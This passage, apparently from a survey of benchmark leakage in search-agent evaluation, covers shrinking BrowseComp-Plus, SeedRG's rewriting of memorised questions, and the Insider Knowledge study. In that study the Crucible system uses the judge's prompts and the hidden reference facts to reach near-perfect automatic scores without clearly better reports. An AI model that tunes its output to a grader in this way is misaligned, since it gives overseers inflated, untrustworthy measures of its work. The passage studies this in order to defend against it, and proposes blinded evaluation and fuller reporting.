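The team dropped 436 of BrowseComp's questions, or 34%. Of these, 42 needed distances from Google Maps, which a saved page can't supply. The remaining questions probably favour evidence that o3 or a student could find when they already knew the answer. *UniACE* (2026) tried to restore the dropped questions by using agents based on GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro to find new pages. This could favour evidence that those models find easily.

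A fixed set also can't test whether an agent can find today's news, use an interactive page, or watch a video. And 100,195 documents chosen around 830 questions are much easier to search than the web. The team added about 9.7 million web pages and concluded that the ranking of search tools and agents stayed the same, but for Qwen3-32B, the advantage of searching by meaning over BM25 shrank from 6.9 points to 1.7. They tested only two agents on the larger set, both weak.

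In *CMASS*, Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues (2026) address the problem of size by using ClimbMix, a collection of 553 million documents that NVIDIA assembled for training models, independently of any benchmark. Because ClimbMix had to support every clue, they could keep only 80 of the BrowseComp-Plus questions, and had to revise more than half of those. *CORE* (2026) still uses all 830 questions with the original documents.

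Answering from memory is still a problem in the larger collection. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 52.5% of the 80 questions without search and 85.0% with it. On HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from different Wikipedia articles, it scored 89.7% without search and 94.6% with it. Because search adds only about five points on HotpotQA, the benchmark is a poor measure of how well an agent searches.

### SeedRG: rewriting questions that models know

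Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation*, tackle this problem with SeedRG, which replaces the facts in a question but keeps the reasoning. (They are a different group from the Liu and colleagues who worked on Wikipedia openings.) It works as follows:

1. A language model reads a question and its supporting passages, and draws a graph of the entities and the relations that lead to the answer.
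2. It invents a replacement of the same type for each entity, such as one band for another.
3. The program makes the same replacements in the question, the answer and the passages.
4. It draws the graph again and rejects the rewrite if the structure has changed.
5. It asks a model the new question three times without the passages. If any response contains the answer, it tries other replacements.

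One original question asks for the nationality of the lead singer of the Hurlingham Reggae Band, and the answer is Italian-Scottish. The rewrite changes the band's name to "Mellow Vibes Harmony" and the answer to Galician-Welsh.

GPT-4o-mini wrote the new questions, and the researchers tested three other models on them. The table shows accuracy without any passages, before and after rewriting.

| Question set | Questions | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
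|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 74 | 50.0% → 1.4% | 45.9% → 13.5% | 31.1% → 4.1% |
| WikiHop | 70 | 62.9% → 11.4% | 38.6% → 12.9% | 40.0% → 5.7% |
| QASC (science, multiple choice) | 100 | 75.0% → 14.0% | 82.0% → 17.0% | 77.0% → 16.0% |

The paper's text gives a range of 31% to 78% for the original sets, but its results reach 82%. The often quoted range of 1.4% to 13.5% after rewriting covers only HotpotQA. The paper also says that SeedRG reduces this kind of leakage by at least 78%, while the table implies reductions of 67% to 97%, which are still substantial. Simply asking a model to write new questions with unfamiliar facts worked much less well, leaving 18% to 53% answerable from memory.

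It is less clear whether the rewrites are as difficult as the originals. With the correct passages supplied, GPT-5's accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 83.8% on the originals to 43.2% on the rewrites, and accuracy fell for every model on every set. The models may have been relying on memory even when they had the passages, in which case the lower score is more accurate. The replacements may also have made some passages confusing or inconsistent. The graph check can't distinguish these explanations, because a question can keep its structure and still read badly. Having people answer a sample of the rewrites would help.

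Invented facts also limit what the test can measure. An agent searching the live web will never find Mellow Vibes Harmony, so the rewritten passages have to be in a closed index. The questions can't test how well an agent weighs real sources, because background knowledge that would normally help is useless or misleading. Once the rewrites are public, models can train on them too, although SeedRG can produce new ones cheaply. Questions written by experts, as in *LiveBrowseComp*, use real facts but cost much more to replace.

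### Hiding the references from developers

A developer who knows what earns a high score can build a system to produce it, even if the system never retrieves the source. *Insider Knowledge* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this raises scores, using 19 report requests from TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations. For each request, human assessors had written about 10 to 20 questions with correct answers, which served as the facts a good report should contain. A language-model judge checked whether each sentence of a report contained any of these facts and whether its citations supported it.

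The researchers built a system called Crucible, which guesses what facts a report should contain, finds sentences about them, and assembles the sentences with citations. They then gave it two kinds of inside knowledge. One was the judge's prompts, which Crucible used to test its sentences and discard those that would fail. The other was the assessors' list of facts, which replaced its guesses.

The prompts improved citation support by 18% to 20% relative to the basic system, but Crucible usually covered fewer of the expected facts because it had discarded sentences. The list of facts improved coverage by 44% to 59%. Combining the prompts with the list produced near-perfect scores of 0.97 to 0.99 on every measure.

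These gains don't clearly show that the reports improved. Crucible and the judge used the same language model, which makes it easier for Crucible to satisfy the judge. When the researchers compared two reports on one topic, they disagreed about which contained more relevant facts, though one trusted the citations more in the version with inside knowledge. In a later evaluation, checking citations with the judge's prompts raised the automatic score for citation support from 0.83 to 0.99. In a separate task where people judged the citations, Crucible's variants scored between 0.59 and 0.80. The tasks differ, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests that the automatic score was too generous.

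Secrecy is most justified for the expected facts, because they restate the reference. Dietz and colleagues recommend blinded evaluation, in which developers submit a system to a platform that runs it on material they can't see. CMASS does this partially, publishing questions and answers but withholding the labels for each reasoning step. Its team scores submitted runs against those labels. In their medical study, Wang and colleagues propose requiring registration to access benchmark files and setting terms that forbid reposting them.

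Keeping references secret prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in them. Expert checks found errors in many of the translation references discussed earlier, and such errors would stay in use longer in a hidden set. A reasonable compromise is to let independent reviewers inspect the references during the test and to publish them once a new set has replaced them.

### What to report

Readers can judge a score only if they know what the system could reach. A report on a benchmark result should include:

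- The origin of the references, separately for each language. This covers the corpus, the date it became public, and any machine translation or other machine output that people edited.
- The system's training sources and cut-off date, its retrieval databases, its search service, and every other tool that can reach the web. If a company doesn't disclose its training data, the report should say so.
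- All exclusions, with the full list of blocked addresses, dates and documents. The report should say whether an instruction or a technical block enforced each one, and whether known copies still got through in a trial.
- The overlap method, including which texts the testers compared, the unit of text, the formula, the threshold, and the error rates from a hand-checked sample.
- The number of leaked and clean items and the score on each subset, for every system and language. Scores without search, and on the leaked items with the source blocked, make these figures much easier to interpret.
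- Logs of every search, the addresses it returned, and the text of each page as the agent saw it, since the page may later change. Testers should keep any log that contains answers behind registration, so that later agents can't find it.
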